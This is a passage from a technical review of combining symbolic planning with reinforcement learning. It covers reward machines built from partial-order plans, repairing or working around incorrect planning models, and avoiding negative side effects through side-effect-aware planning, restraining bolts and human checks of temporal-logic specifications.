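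When the labelling function detects the effects of an action, the machine updates its planning state. It moves forward if the sequence so far, with that action added, is part of a saved plan, moves to the success state if the goal is met, and otherwise stays where it is. It gives a reward of −1 at each step until the task is complete and 0 on completion, so the agent receives no bonus for individual plan steps. The machine's state only shows the agent which stage it has reached, but an engineer could also reward progress by adding a potential over these states.

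Varricchione and colleagues prove that the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from any single partial-order plan. The best policy under the single-plan machine is at least as good as the best one under any sequential plan that fits that partial-order plan. The proof uses the same argument that Illanes and colleagues used to rank methods.

### When all the plans are still too few

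The best policy that the machine allows may be worse than the best policy in the environment. The two are equally good if the planning domain is what Varricchione and colleagues call adequate for the goal. For the domain to be adequate, it must contain the goal's fluents, and a policy that reaches the goal in the fewest moves must produce the labels of some plan in an order that the plan permits.

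If the engineer left grass out of the domain, for example, the program would find only the plan for the iron bridge. The domain would be inadequate for any robot that could build a rope bridge sooner. Adequacy is hard to confirm in advance because it depends on the best policy, which the agent hasn't learned yet, so the engineer has to check whether the model leaves out any ways of reaching the goal.

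The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of actions. If a goal has ten parts and there are two ways to achieve each part, there are 1,024 combinations of methods.

The construction makes this growth worse by recording the exact order of events. For visiting A, B, C and D, it produces 42 machine states, although 16 are enough. For ten places, it produces more than 6.2 million, although 1,024 are enough. A program could merge states that have the same current facts and allow the same continuations, but it would still have to handle the large number of plans. Varricchione and colleagues suggest using a planner that returns only a limited, varied set of good plans.

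### The three CraftWorld tasks

Varricchione and colleagues tested their machines on three tasks in CraftWorld, the grid from the bridge example:

| Task | Partial-order plans | Sequential plans |
|---|---|---|
| Build a bridge | 2 | 4 |
| Build a bridge and collect gold | 2 | 4 |
| Collect gold or a gem | 3 | 7 |

To get the gem, the agent has to turn wood into a stick, combine the stick with iron to make an axe, and then mine the gem. Each task had ten maps of 41 × 41 cells. On each map, the researchers trained one agent with the permissive machine and one with each single-plan machine, for 10 million steps per agent. Every move had a reward of −1, there was no discounting, and an attempt lasted at most 1,000 steps. They tested each agent every 10,000 steps from five fixed starting positions.

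In all three tasks, agents with the permissive machine ended with higher rewards than agents with a single partial-order plan, which did better than agents with a sequential plan. But the permissive agents' rewards took longer to stabilize, especially in the gold-or-gem task, because these agents had more combinations of position and machine state to learn. In the bridge task, nine machine states and 1,681 cells make up to 15,129 combinations, compared with 6,724 for a four-state sequential machine.

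On one gold-or-gem map, the fastest plan from the agent's starting position was to get the gem. The agents compared there did as follows:

| Machine | Steps to finish |
|---|---|
| All partial-order plans | 60 |
| Gem only | 60 |
| Gold by rope bridge | 63 |
| Gold by iron bridge | Did not finish after 10 million training steps |

The permissive agent found the right plan without anyone choosing it in advance, but an agent that started with the right plan did just as well. The overall comparison also favours the permissive agent because the researchers chose maps where the fastest plan depended on the starting position, and they pooled the results of good and bad single plans. So the experiments are good evidence that allowing all plans is better than picking one without knowing the map, but they don't show that it is better than picking one carefully.

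### Dylan: a planner as the reward model

*Learning from Less* (Ye, Arenz and Kersting, 2025) presents Dylan, a differentiable planner. An ordinary logical rule either applies or doesn't, but Dylan gives facts and rules numerical weights, so a program can calculate how a small change in a weight would affect the result and adjust the weights by gradient descent. GPT-4o drafted the rules for the experiments, and people checked and corrected them.

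Dylan estimates how likely each candidate plan is to reach the goal and selects the best one. When the agent completes the next action in that plan, it receives

max(λ − steps taken / steps allowed, 0)

where λ is a number set by the designer. The agent receives nothing for completing actions out of order.

This reward can change which policy is best because it is not a difference in potential. Suppose λ is 1, an attempt may last 1,000 steps, and the selected plan is to get a key, open a red door and reach the goal. An agent that completes these actions at steps 20, 40 and 60 receives 0.98, 0.96 and 0.94 from Dylan. If the environment gives 1 for reaching the goal, the agent's total is 3.88 without discounting. An agent that walks through an open blue door and reaches the goal in 15 steps receives only the environment's 1. Dylan's reward for each action falls with time, but not by enough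 to make the shorter route better.

A second version also adds a reward at every step, based on the combined probability of all the candidate plans. A positive reward at every step could teach the agent to avoid finishing, so Ye, Arenz and Kersting subtract a constant that keeps this part of the reward negative. The extra rewards in this version don't cancel out either.

The researchers tested Dylan in versions of DoorKey where the agent could use either of two doors. On a 12 × 12 grid, its rewards helped two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, learn faster. On a 16 × 16 grid, PPO settled on a good policy only with Dylan. On an 8 × 8 grid, the version that considers all the plans was slightly faster than the single-plan version. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the environment supplied exact symbolic facts. The experiments also didn't compare Dylan with potential-based shaping,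 so they don't show whether giving up that method's guarantee brought any benefit.

Dylan can also combine existing skills without further training. Agents using it this way reached the goal while avoiding a trap in 98.2% of attempts, compared with 42% for PPO. But the PPO agent had trained only to reach the goal, so this result shows the value of combining skills and is not evidence that Dylan's rewards help.

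### Newer machines and rewards

*Concurrent Multiagent Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machines* (Trapasso and Jonsson, 2025) extends reward machines to teams by turning one partial-order plan into a separate machine for each agent. In the paper's example, one agent can carry a pen, but two have to push a heavy box together. Each agent learns its own part of the plan and waits when a joint action needs another agent that isn't ready. The planner handles the coordination, so the agents don't have to explore every combination of their moves. This makes larger teams practical, but the method goes back to using a single plan.

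*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) gives reward machines a stack, a memory in which the last item stored is the first one out. With it, an agent can find treasure in a maze and retrace its path back. A finite machine can't track such paths if their length is unlimited. *Leveraging Reward Machines for Efficient Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Aronis, Dastani and colleagues, 2026) applies reward machines to tasks with conflicting objectives.

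Parac and Ardon avoid unnecessary ordering without listing any plans. They prompt a language model to write a separate machine for each independent part of a task, and a program then combines the machines. For example, four two-state machines for visiting A, B, C and D combine into one 16-state machine that favors no order of visits.

*Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) uses planning problems to score the individual steps of a solution. An action scores 1.0 if it belongs to any optimal plan, 0.75 if it is valid but belongs to none, and 0.5 if the best continuation has to return to an earlier state. Like the permissive machine, this method doesn't penalize a good solution for differing from one chosen plan. The scores are training data for reward models. Simply adding them up as an agent's reward could favor longer solutions, because ten valid but wasteful steps would earn 7.5 while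 a perfect five-step solution would earn 5.

### How much order to impose

If the user requires a particular order, the engineer should put it in the goal, for example with a B-after-A fluent. Otherwise, the plan's order is only advice. Potential-based shaping is the safest way to give that advice, because the agent can still learn a better order. Starting with one plan is sensible, especially when training time is short or the agent explores poorly, as in the flag maze.

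If the engineer uses a reward machine, it should normally come from a partial-order plan, since a sequential plan adds constraints the task doesn't need. The engineer can then estimate how many moves each alternative plan would take from a sample of starting positions, and add any plan that is much shorter from some of them. Saving 3 steps out of 63, as in the gold-or-gem example, probably wouldn't justify a larger machine. Including every plan makes sense when there are few of them, the quality of the final policy matters most, and the agent has enough training time to learn which plan suits each starting position.

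## Learning with a wrong or incomplete planning model

Mistakes in the domain model affect every use of a plan, from choosing skills to building reward machines. Some mistakes are almost inevitable because full consistency is hard to achieve, but the agent's experience reveals many of them. Researchers have used that experience to correct the model, and have also found ways to rely less on the model.

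### How each error shows up

| Error | Example | What goes wrong | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing precondition | In the model, a pickaxe needs only wood. In the environment, it also needs iron. | The option for making a pickaxe never succeeds | Start the option with various extra items in hand and see which ones make it work |
| Missing effect | Building a bridge at the factory uses up the iron, but the model leaves has-iron true | A later step that needs iron fails | Compare the labels after each option with the predicted ones, and find the earliest mismatch |
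| Missing action | The OfficeWorld model has no get-mail action | The planner finds no plan for delivering mail | Record a run that does deliver mail, and look for a label change that no action explains |
| Missing fluent | The robot runs on a battery, but no fluent records its charge | The same option, started from the same labels, sometimes works and sometimes doesn't | Test whether the low-level state predicts success better than the labels do |

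An engineer should measure an option's success by whether it achieves the action's effects, because the option can meet its stopping condition even when the action is missing a precondition. If deliver-coffee had no precondition in OfficeWorld, its option would still stop at the office every time, so a success rate based on stopping would be perfect even if the robot arrived without coffee.

A planner also finds no plan if the goal is impossible or if the model includes a precondition that the environment doesn't have. The check for a missing action therefore starts from a successful run, which shows that the goal is possible. If the run includes an action taken when one of its preconditions in the model was not met, the environment doesn't have that precondition.

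Random failures can look like the effect of a missing fluent. Suppose an option succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts from states with the same labels. If it succeeded in 48 of the 50 attempts with a full battery and 2 of the 50 with a low one, the model needs a battery fluent. If it succeeded about half the time at both levels, the battery isn't the cause.

An option can also fail because it needs more practice, or because the agent is using the wrong skill. *Experience-based Knowledge Correction for Robust Planning in Minecraft* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent, XENON, that distinguishes a wrong skill from a wrong precondition using only a success or failure signal. XENON obtains items by mining, crafting or smelting, and a language model drafts the list of ingredients for each item. For each item, XENON rules out an action once its failures outnumber its successes by a set margin.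 With a margin of two, XENON concludes that the ingredient list is wrong after two failed attempts each at mining, crafting and smelting. It then uses the ingredients of similarly named items that it has already obtained, and restarts the counts. When it obtains the item, it records what it used.

XENON learned these requirements better than earlier agents, even when the researchers changed the game's rules. The method takes little effort because there are only three actions to rule out. With dozens of actions, an engineer would first have to narrow them down to those that could plausibly produce the effect.

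### Taking only subgoals from the model

Guan, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2022), in *Leveraging Approximate Symbolic Models for Reinforcement Learning via Skill Diversity*, leave the faulty model uncorrected but use less of its information. In their Household environment, a robot has to pick up a red key, recharge its battery, open a door and reach a square in the next room. The model wrongly assumes that any of three keys opens the door and that the door stays ajar after the robot has gone through. The real door closes by itself, so the robot is never in the next room with the door ajar, and an option that ends only when all the modeled effects of "pass through door" hold will never end.

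Their method has three steps:

1. A program finds the model's landmarks, the facts that every plan makes true, along with any ordering that all the plans share. It keeps only the goal and the landmarks that appear in preconditions.
2. For each landmark, the agent learns several skills that make it true but end in different low-level states.
3. A meta-controller learns which skill to use for each landmark.

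In the Household model, the robot must first have a key. It must then open the door and be charged, in either order, before it enters the final room and goes to its destination. "Door ajar" is not a precondition of any action, so the program drops it and the mistake does no harm.

The diverse skills deal with the wrong keys. When skill z ends in a state s where the landmark holds, it receives the reward

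1 + α log p(z|s)

where p(z|s) is the probability that z was the skill running, given that a run ended in s. Suppose the agent uses two skills equally often and both fetch the nearest key. Then p(z|s) is 0.5, and with α = 0.5 each skill receives about 0.65. If one of them learns to fetch a different key, both receive 1. The researchers keep the penalty below 1, so reaching the landmark is always better than not reaching it. With three skills, the agent can learn to fetch all three keys, and the meta-controller discovers which one leads to the goal.

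The same technique can make up for missing fluents. In a second version of the task, the model had fluents only for the door and the robot's location, not for keys or the battery. An agent with one skill for entering the final room learned to open the door without recharging, and then ran out of power. An agent with several skills also learned to arrive with a charged battery.

Guan and colleagues prove that the landmarks are usable if the model meets two conditions. The goal fluents must be true only in real goal states, and at least one successful run must make the fluents true in the same order as some plan in the model. The symbolic actions don't have to be possible.

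They also tested the method on crafting a ladder, which needed more wood than the model listed, and on a game based on *Montezuma's Revenge* with a ladder that broke after one use. Over ten random seeds, their agents solved every task with high success rates. All the other methods failed, including plan-following agents like those of Illanes and colleagues, agents with one skill per landmark, and Q-learning with or without shaping rewards for landmarks. With accurate models, the plan-following agents and the agents with one skill per landmark succeeded every time.

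The researchers designed the tasks around errors that a single skill can't overcome. The results are therefore good evidence that diverse skills can make up for missing knowledge, but they don't show how common such errors are. The method also scales poorly with the number of skills. With five landmarks and three skills for each, the meta-controller must choose among 3⁵ = 243 combinations. The skills may also differ in ways that don't matter, such as which decorations the robot broke on the way. The method needs accurate labels for the fluents it has. It also doesn't correct the model, so the same mistakes will affect the next task.

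### Learning an action that is missing

When the planner finds no plan, the agent can try to learn the missing action. Sarathy, Kasenberg and colleagues (2021), in *SPOTTER*, demonstrate this with a grid puzzle in which a ball blocks a locked door. The planning model lets the agent go to objects, pick them up and use a key, but has no way to move the ball safely out of the way. The system, SPOTTER, works as follows:

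1. When the planner finds no plan, the agent explores with low-level moves.
2. After each move, the planner tries again from the new labels. Eventually the agent happens to move the ball, and the planner finds a plan to fetch the key and open the door.
3. The program regresses the goal through that plan. The resulting facts, such as an unblocked door and free hands, become the effects of a new action.
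4. A separate learner trains a skill to bring about those facts, with a reward of 1 for success.
5. The program looks for preconditions from which the skill works well, and adds the finished action to the domain.

In step 5, the program looks for sets of facts that the planner can already achieve and from which the skill's average value is above 0.9. The experiments use a discount factor of 0.99, so if a skill receives its reward only once, its value falls below 0.9 when it takes more than 11 moves, even if it always succeeds. The threshold therefore excludes slow skills as well as unreliable ones, and an engineer with a larger map would have to lower it.

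The SPOTTER agent had to open the door, then open it with the ball in the way, and finally reach a square in the far room with the ball in the way again. Training on these three puzzles lasted 10,000, 20,000 and 10,000 episodes, respectively. The agent learned to move the ball in the second puzzle and used the new action in the third without further learning. Q-learning agents, including two that could use the same hand-written skills, needed about 800,000 to 1 million episodes to converge.

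Early versions of a learned action can be too narrow. In a longer run, one learner had produced 9,049 different sets of preconditions for the same skill by episode 29,500, and more general sets had replaced almost all the earlier ones by episode 30,000. An engineer who lets the learner run longer will therefore get an action that applies in more situations.

SPOTTER needs a complete set of fluents, correct labels and accurate existing actions. If no fluent recorded whether the door was blocked, the planner would keep returning the same plan and the agent would keep failing at the door. The learned skill also depends on the exact layout and wouldn't work if the door moved by one cell. Sarathy and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary reinforcement learning eventually overtakes SPOTTER on any single task, so the new action is most valuable if later tasks use it.

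Lorang, Lu and Scheutz (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven Imagination*, also handle actions that have stopped working. Suppose a robot can't reach a table because someone has closed a door. The system first bars "reach" for the table only, since the action may still work for a chair or the kitchen. The robot then explores, with extra reward for transitions it couldn't predict, and the system generalizes from the label changes it observes. After picking up an apple, for example, the robot can plan to pick up an orange it has never touched.

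Such plans may be wrong, so the system uses them only to build a reward machine that guides training. If the agent's rewards don't improve, the system raises the cost of the actions in the plan, and the planner eventually produces a different plan. In a simulated robot-arm environment with a series of unexpected changes, this system learned faster than earlier hybrids of planning and reinforcement learning. But the system reuses the existing fluents, so it can't learn that the door matters unless a fluent already records whether the door is open.

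Repairing a single step isn't always best. *Learning to Bridge the Gap* (2024) points out that earlier methods for adding or adapting skills assume the rest of the plan is still right, so they learn to get past the error and then resume the plan. If a closed door makes a different route shorter, a robot trained this way will still learn to get past the door.

### Planning only as far as the model is accurate

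A planning model can be accurate for part of a task but inadequate for planning the whole. *SAGE* (Chester, Dann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a taxi driver whose road map is enough to plan a trip but doesn't show where the next passenger will appear. The paper calls a model myopic if it can't support long-term planning, and abstract if it lacks the detail needed to control individual movements.

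SAGE adds learning above and below the planner. A meta-controller sets a symbolic goal, such as "passenger delivered, taxi empty and in square (4, 6)". The planner finds the steps, and a low-level controller carries them out. The environment's rewards train the meta-controller. If it sets a goal for which no plan exists, it receives a penalty immediately, so the agent doesn't waste moves on that goal.

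In the taxi tests, passengers always appeared in the top-left corner of a grid and wanted to go to the bottom right. The planning model included the roads and the rules for carrying passengers but not this pattern. A planner with the fixed goal of delivering the current passenger waited in the bottom right after each trip. SAGE learned to return to the top left, and its policy was close to optimal on grids from 5 × 5 to 20 × 20.

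A second test had nine rooms, with coins to collect and obstacles that the agent could clear with tools it had made. After 6 million frames, SAGE collected about 65 of the 75 coins. An agent with the same trained skills but no planner often got stuck in the first room, so the planner accounts for most of the difference. However, training those skills had already taken another 40 million frames, and Chester and colleagues ran only three random seeds.

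The fluents must still be able to express useful intermediate goals. If no fluent described the taxi's position, the meta-controller could not send the taxi back to the top left. The model must also be accurate over the length of each short plan. Within those limits, an engineer can leave out anything the meta-controller can learn from rewards.

### Learning every action during training

An engineer can also supply only the fluents and labels and let the agent construct the symbolic actions. *Creativity of AI* (Zhuo, Deng and colleagues, 2021) describes SORL, which Yao and colleagues later compared with their named skills. As in Yao and colleagues' system, each new kind of label change becomes a symbolic action. Its effects are the labels that changed, and its preconditions are all the labels that held before the change. Actions that the agent hasn't yet mastered get a bonus, which makes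 the planner more likely to include them.

In OfficeWorld, SORL discovered an action that delivers coffee and mail together, the same action an engineer has to add when repairing the hand-written model. In the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, SORL reached the maximum reward of 400 after 0.7 million samples, while two other hierarchical methods, one of which used a hand-written planning model, needed more than 1.5 million. SORL learned 11 symbolic actions but only 7 options, because actions with the same effects share an option.

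SORL's preconditions are too specific because it copies every label into them, so fetching coffee after visiting A is a different action from fetching coffee after visiting B. With the fluents visited-A to visited-D, get-coffee would have 16 versions, and the agent would have to observe each one before the planner could use it. SORL also assumes the labels are correct, so a labelling error could become an action.

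### Learning actions from limited records

With enough examples, a program can work out the correct preconditions and effects, and sometimes the fluents too. *Learning Lifted Action Models from Traces with Minimal Information* (Gösgens, Jansen and Geffner, 2026) builds on SIFT, an algorithm that learns from lists of actions with no information about the states between them.

SIFT considers possible facts, each defined by which actions would make it true or false, and keeps those that fit the record. It assumes that no action makes a fact true when it is already true, or false when it is already false. If a robot's record alternates between pick(box) and drop(), a fact that pick makes true and drop makes false fits the record and corresponds to holding the box. A fact that every pick makes true and nothing makes false doesn't fit, because the second pick would make it true when it was already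 true.

The two new algorithms need less detail about each action:

| Algorithm | Actions in a delivery task | What it has to observe |
|---|---|---|
| SIFT | move(from, to), pick(object, cell), drop(object, cell) | Nothing else |
| SIFT+ | move(to), pick(object), drop() | Nothing else |
| SYNTH+ | left, right, up, down, pick(object), drop() | The robot's position and which cells are next to each other |

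The less the record contains about each action, the more the program has to observe about the state. Gösgens and colleagues prove that SIFT+ can recover an equivalent model, meaning one that allows the same action sequences, from a suitable set of records. The proof also requires that SIFT's assumption holds, that the agent can always return to its initial state, and that the program can infer the omitted details one at a time, without circular dependencies.

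In tests on 14 versions of standard planning domains, SIFT+ learned models that correctly classified every test sequence as possible or impossible, though the records contained only 55% of the details in the original actions on average. Learning took from 2 seconds to about 31 hours. SYNTH+ also learned correct models in its three test domains.

OfficeWorld doesn't meet these conditions. Its get-coffee action applies even when the robot already has coffee, and delivered-coffee never becomes false, so the robot can't return to its initial state within an attempt. The conditions aren't strictly necessary, and the algorithm learned some domains in which the agent can't always return. But the records also have to be free of errors and already divided into named symbolic actions, and records of low-level robot moves aren't divided this way. The learned facts have no names, so someone would have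 to work out what they mean before a user could put them in a goal.

*Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) starts with a given vocabulary and hides part of what the learner sees, either random regions or exactly the region where the action had its effect. Its method, NeSyAM, proved robust to this loss of information in the experiments. One of the two scores penalizes invented preconditions and effects, unlike the scores for LLM-DMGR's drafts.

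### Learning the skills and the model together

In *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options and Abstract World Model*, Piriyakulkij, Lehrach and colleagues (2026) train options and a planning model at the same time, and phase out the model's influence as the options improve. Their system, AgentOWL, receives a list of goals ordered from easy to hard. Its planning model predicts which goals will hold after each option ends. A language model writes the small programs that make up the planning model, and AgentOWL adjusts the programs' weights to match what the agent observes. The planning model starts from the assumption that an option achieves its own goal and leaves the others unchanged, so it needs few examples.

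For each new goal, AgentOWL trains one policy inside the model, where practice uses no steps in the real environment, and another in the real environment. The agent follows the policy from the model with probability ε, which falls from 1 to 0 over training, and otherwise follows the one from the environment. A wrong model can therefore waste early exploration, but the final policy doesn't depend on the model. If the agent still can't reach the goal, a language model suggests an earlier goal as a starting point, and the agent learns a new option from there.

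AgentOWL mastered more options than three versions of deep Q-learning in tests on three difficult Atari games and a simulated block-stacking robot. One of those versions had the same hierarchy of options but no model. An option counted as mastered once it succeeded in half of its last 100 attempts. In most tests, removing the suggested starting points or the measures that stabilize training made AgentOWL's results worse.

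The model also helped in new situations. In the game *Private Eye*, the researchers moved the agent to an unfamiliar starting place and gave it an option for returning to the usual one. The agent then reached each of three known goals in every attempt. Without that option, it reached them in 2%, 1% and 26% of attempts. In block stacking, the agent succeeded in all 100 attempts with a layout it had never seen, compared with 73% for ordinary deep Q-learning.

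These results come from three random seeds. The environments supplied the objects and their positions as symbols, and people or a language model had ordered the goals. AgentOWL is designed for fewer than 100 goals, because training takes more computing power with more goals. A taskable environment can have millions of possible goals, so an engineer would have to choose a short list of useful ones.

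### Repair, loosen or fall back

The engineer should first check whether the goal needs a fluent that the model lacks. For example, a request for hot coffee needs a fluent for whether the coffee is hot. If the fluent is missing, none of these remedies will help until someone adds it.

If the goal is right, the engineer should repair the model when the same mismatch recurs, the existing fluents can describe the correction, and more tasks will use the model. Adding an observed effect or precondition takes minutes, but learning a new action takes thousands of episodes, so it is worthwhile only if later tasks are likely to need that action.

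Loosening the plan makes more sense when nobody can identify the cause, when the fluents can't express it, or when the model will serve only one task. This works if successful runs pass through the model's landmarks in the right order. The engineer can then keep the landmarks, drop the steps between them, and train several skills for each landmark. If a landmark turns out to be unnecessary, potential-based shaping is safer because the agent can still learn to skip it.

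The engineer should fall back on rewarding only the goal if successful runs ignore the landmarks, or if agents with the plan learn no faster than agents without it. This works only if the agent sometimes reaches the goal by exploring. In Guan and colleagues' tasks, plain Q-learning failed every time. A reasonable check is to run 1,000 independent attempts. If none succeeds, the success rate is probably below 0.3%, and the engineer would do better to find out what the model is missing.

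## Checking the specification and the behaviour it produces

An agent can reach a correctly labelled goal every time and still do damage on the way. A goal constrains only the fluents it lists, so the agent is penalized for other changes only if the environment's own rewards penalize them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) calls such damage a negative side effect and argues that designers who write "perform task X" usually want X done subject to common-sense constraints that they did not write down.

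### A coffee delivery that breaks a vase

Suppose the robot is holding coffee 9 steps from the office, and a vase stands on the direct route. Going around it takes 13 steps. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting and no bonus.

If no fluent describes the vase, the goal is ⟨{delivered-coffee}, ∅⟩. The short route has a return of −9 and the long one −13, so the best policy takes the short route and breaks the vase. Both routes end with the same labels, so a program that reads only labels can't distinguish them. The same is true of OfficeWorld's decorations, which only the hand-written penalty protects. Engineers can expect such gaps. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2021) regard some incompleteness as inevitable in any model of a complex real-world setting.

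Now suppose the engineer adds the fluent vase-broken and the user keeps the same goal. The reward and the best policy don't change, but the short route now ends with vase-broken among the labels, so a program can detect the damage.

A user could easily leave the fluent out. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, list reasons people write incomplete goals. The user may not realize that the robot could hit the vase, may not know that the vocabulary has a fluent for it, or may expect the system to apply common sense as a human helper would. They argue that these gaps were less likely when one person wrote both the model and the goal. They are concerned with models learned from data, but a taskable environment also separates writing the model from writing the goal.

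Finally, suppose the user writes ⟨{delivered-coffee}, {vase-broken}⟩. Breaking the vase now rules out success, so an agent trained directly on this goal takes the 13-step route. An agent that follows a plan may still break the vase, because its option for walking to the office has a separate stopping condition, ⟨{at-office}, ∅⟩, and the shortest way to meet that condition goes through the vase. The robot would then reach the office having already failed the task. The engineer can fix this by adding vase-broken to the option's stopping condition as a fluent that must be false.

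Including the fluent in the goal still leaves two weaknesses. If someone else broke the vase before the attempt, the goal is impossible and the robot has no reason to deliver the coffee. Using a fluent for "the robot broke the vase" instead would avoid this. And if the short route breaks the vase only one time in ten, the discounted bonus at γ = 0.9 still favours that route, as it did with the staircase.

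Some harms, such as walking across a wet floor, don't show in the final state. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) studies planning with a condition that must stay false throughout the plan, and presents a planner that learns which states inevitably lead to a violation. An engineer who specifies only a final-state goal would need a memory fluent to rule out such harms.

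### Planning around side effects

If the vocabulary includes vase-broken, a planner can favour plans that leave the vase intact, even when the goal doesn't mention it. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) does this by adding two kinds of action to an ordinary planning problem. Once the plan has reached the goal, it must apply one of them to each fluent that the goal doesn't mention. The first applies only if the fluent has the same value as at the start, and adds no penalty. The second applies only if the value has changed, and adds a penalty of 1. The complete plan with the lowest total penalty is therefore one that changes as few unmentioned fluents as possible.

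To use this method for the vase, the engineer has to give the domain model a separate symbolic action for each of the two routes, since deliver-coffee alone doesn't specify the route. Both routes make at-office and visited-office true. The short route also makes vase-broken true, so it has three side effects while the long route has two, and the planner chooses the long route. But if the long route passes through A and B, it also makes visited-A and visited-B true. It then has four side effects, so the planner chooses the short route and the vase is broken. The engineer could give vase-broken a larger weight, but would first have to realize that breaking a vase matters more than visiting a location.

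Klassen and colleagues therefore propose a more general test, under which a plan does harm if it stops other agents from doing something they could have done before. In their example, a robot truck drives to a factory and leaks oil, which animals can't cross, on every cell it touches. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. The direct route blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a plan that cleans the right ones blocks only the beaver's goal of reaching the wood. The raccoon can still reach the fountain by a different path.

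That example separates two things a planner could protect:

- **Goals:** After the truck arrives, the planner copies the state and lets each animal try to reach each of its goals from there, restoring the copy between attempts. Every goal that an animal can't reach adds to the cost.
- **Plans:** The planner regresses each animal's goal through its existing plan, as in execution monitoring. If none of the resulting conditions holds when the truck has finished, the animal can no longer follow its plan, and this adds to the cost.

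The researchers tried these methods on the truck problem and on versions of three standard planning domains. Adding up their results for the ten distinct problems gives these totals:

| What the planner minimizes | Unmentioned fluents changed | Other agents' plans blocked (of 52) | Other agents' goals blocked (of 27) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond ordinary planning | 77 | 40 | 6 |
| Changed fluents | 50 | 33 | 4 |
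| Blocked plans | not reported | 11 | not reported |
| Blocked goals | not reported | not reported | 1 |

Minimizing the number of changed fluents was a poor substitute for planning around what the other agents needed. In the truck problem, it cut the changes from 17 to 13 but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In one floor-painting problem, it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Planning to protect the other agents' goals worked much better, but it took between 14 and 97 seconds on these small problems, compared with about half a second for ordinary planning. The researchers also chose domains where agents could easily get in each other's way, so the totals don't show how much harm the method would prevent elsewhere.

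The designer has to supply fluents that record the damage and a list of what other agents may want to do. The method also assumes that those agents wait until the robot has finished. Minimizing change could cause problems in a busy office. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* points out that an agent penalized for any difference from the starting state would also resist changes made by other people. It suggests comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the robot had stood still.

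*Be Considerate* (2021) brings the idea into reinforcement learning. The agent receives an extra reward that depends on how well others can expect to do afterwards. Some earlier methods protected only the agent's own future abilities, which isn't always enough. Klassen and colleagues note that a tall robot can still reach something it puts on a high shelf, but a shorter agent can't.

A careful plan also doesn't control the agent's moves within each option. If the planner chooses "go around the vase", the agent still needs an option that does so. Lee and colleagues penalize an option for changing facts that its action should leave alone, which would help here as long as vase-broken is one of those facts.

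### Restraining bolts

Sometimes the person who wants the vase protected has no control over the robot's goal or its sensors. De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, propose a separate component for this case, named after a device that restricts droids in *Star Wars*. An authority, such as the manager of a building, writes rules in temporal logic over fluents that the agent can't observe. The bolt then works alongside the agent during training:

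1. A program translates each rule into a finite automaton that tracks progress towards satisfying it.
2. After every move, the bolt reads its own fluents and updates the automaton.
3. It sends the agent the automaton's current state, along with an extra reward whenever the run so far satisfies the rule.
4. The agent learns from its own observations, the automaton's state and the sum of the two rewards.

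This is close to a reward machine, except that the labels stay hidden from the agent. The researchers tested it in three settings:

| Setting | What the agent observes | What only the bolt observes | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Breakout*, a video game | The paddle's position, and the ball's position and direction | Which bricks are left | Clear the columns from left to right |
| Sapientino, an educational robot game | The robot's position and heading | The colour of the current cell, and whether the robot has just beeped | Visit two (or all three) cells of each colour, taking the colours in a set order |
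| Cocktail party | The robot's position, and where the people, drinks and snacks are | Each person's identity and age, and what they have received | Give everyone one drink and one snack, with no alcohol for minors |

Agents learned to follow the rule in all three tests. In *Breakout*, the same bolt worked for an agent that could only move the paddle and for one that could also shoot bricks. The cocktail-party robot, which had two guests to serve, learned its rule after about a minute of simulation. However, the researchers set the time limits so that training would always find a policy that obeyed the rule. The tests therefore show that agents can learn from a bolt, but give little indication of how often learning would fail.

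The party guests also sat in known, fixed positions, so the robot could learn which seat should not get alcohol without knowing anyone's age. If the guests swapped seats between attempts, the robot could not tell which one until the automaton registered a violation. The proof that the method finds an optimal policy has the same problem. It assumes that, given the agent's observation, the automaton's state and the move, the hidden fluents give no further information about what will happen next. This is false if a vase stands in one of two corridors at random and only the bolt can detect it.

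A bolt also can't force the agent to comply. Suppose it gives a reward of 3 for delivering the coffee without breaking the vase, but avoiding the vase adds 4 steps, each with a penalty of 1. The agent still does better by breaking the vase, and it changes its route only if the reward is above 4. De Giacomo and colleagues state that their method doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training, unlike methods that impose hard constraints.

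The authority has to supply the rules, the size of each reward, sensors for its fluents and a simulated version of those sensors for training. It doesn't need a model of how the agent's actions affect the fluents, which makes a bolt easy to add to an existing agent. But proving that the trained agent obeys the rules would require such a model.

### Whether people can check specifications by reading them

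Rules and goals in a formal language are easier to read than a neural network, so researchers often describe them as interpretable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made this claim about temporal logic, and none had tested it on people. They ran such a test with signal temporal logic. As Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) explain in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, this language adds numerical thresholds and time intervals to the usual temporal operators. For example, the formula

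G[0,30] (distance > 1)

is true if the distance stays above 1 from time 0 to time 30.

The 62 participants included 13 who were familiar with formal methods. Each saw 30 specifications for a robot team in a capture-the-flag game on a grid, and had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win. There were three possible answers:

- Every permitted plan wins.
- Some permitted plan loses.
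- No plan can meet the specification.

Participants were 45% accurate on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Guessing among the three answers would score 33%, but approving everything would score about 50%, because half of the specifications in the pool were valid.

The participants usually approved the valid specifications, but they also usually approved those that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Translating the symbols into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. People with formal training did somewhat better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong.

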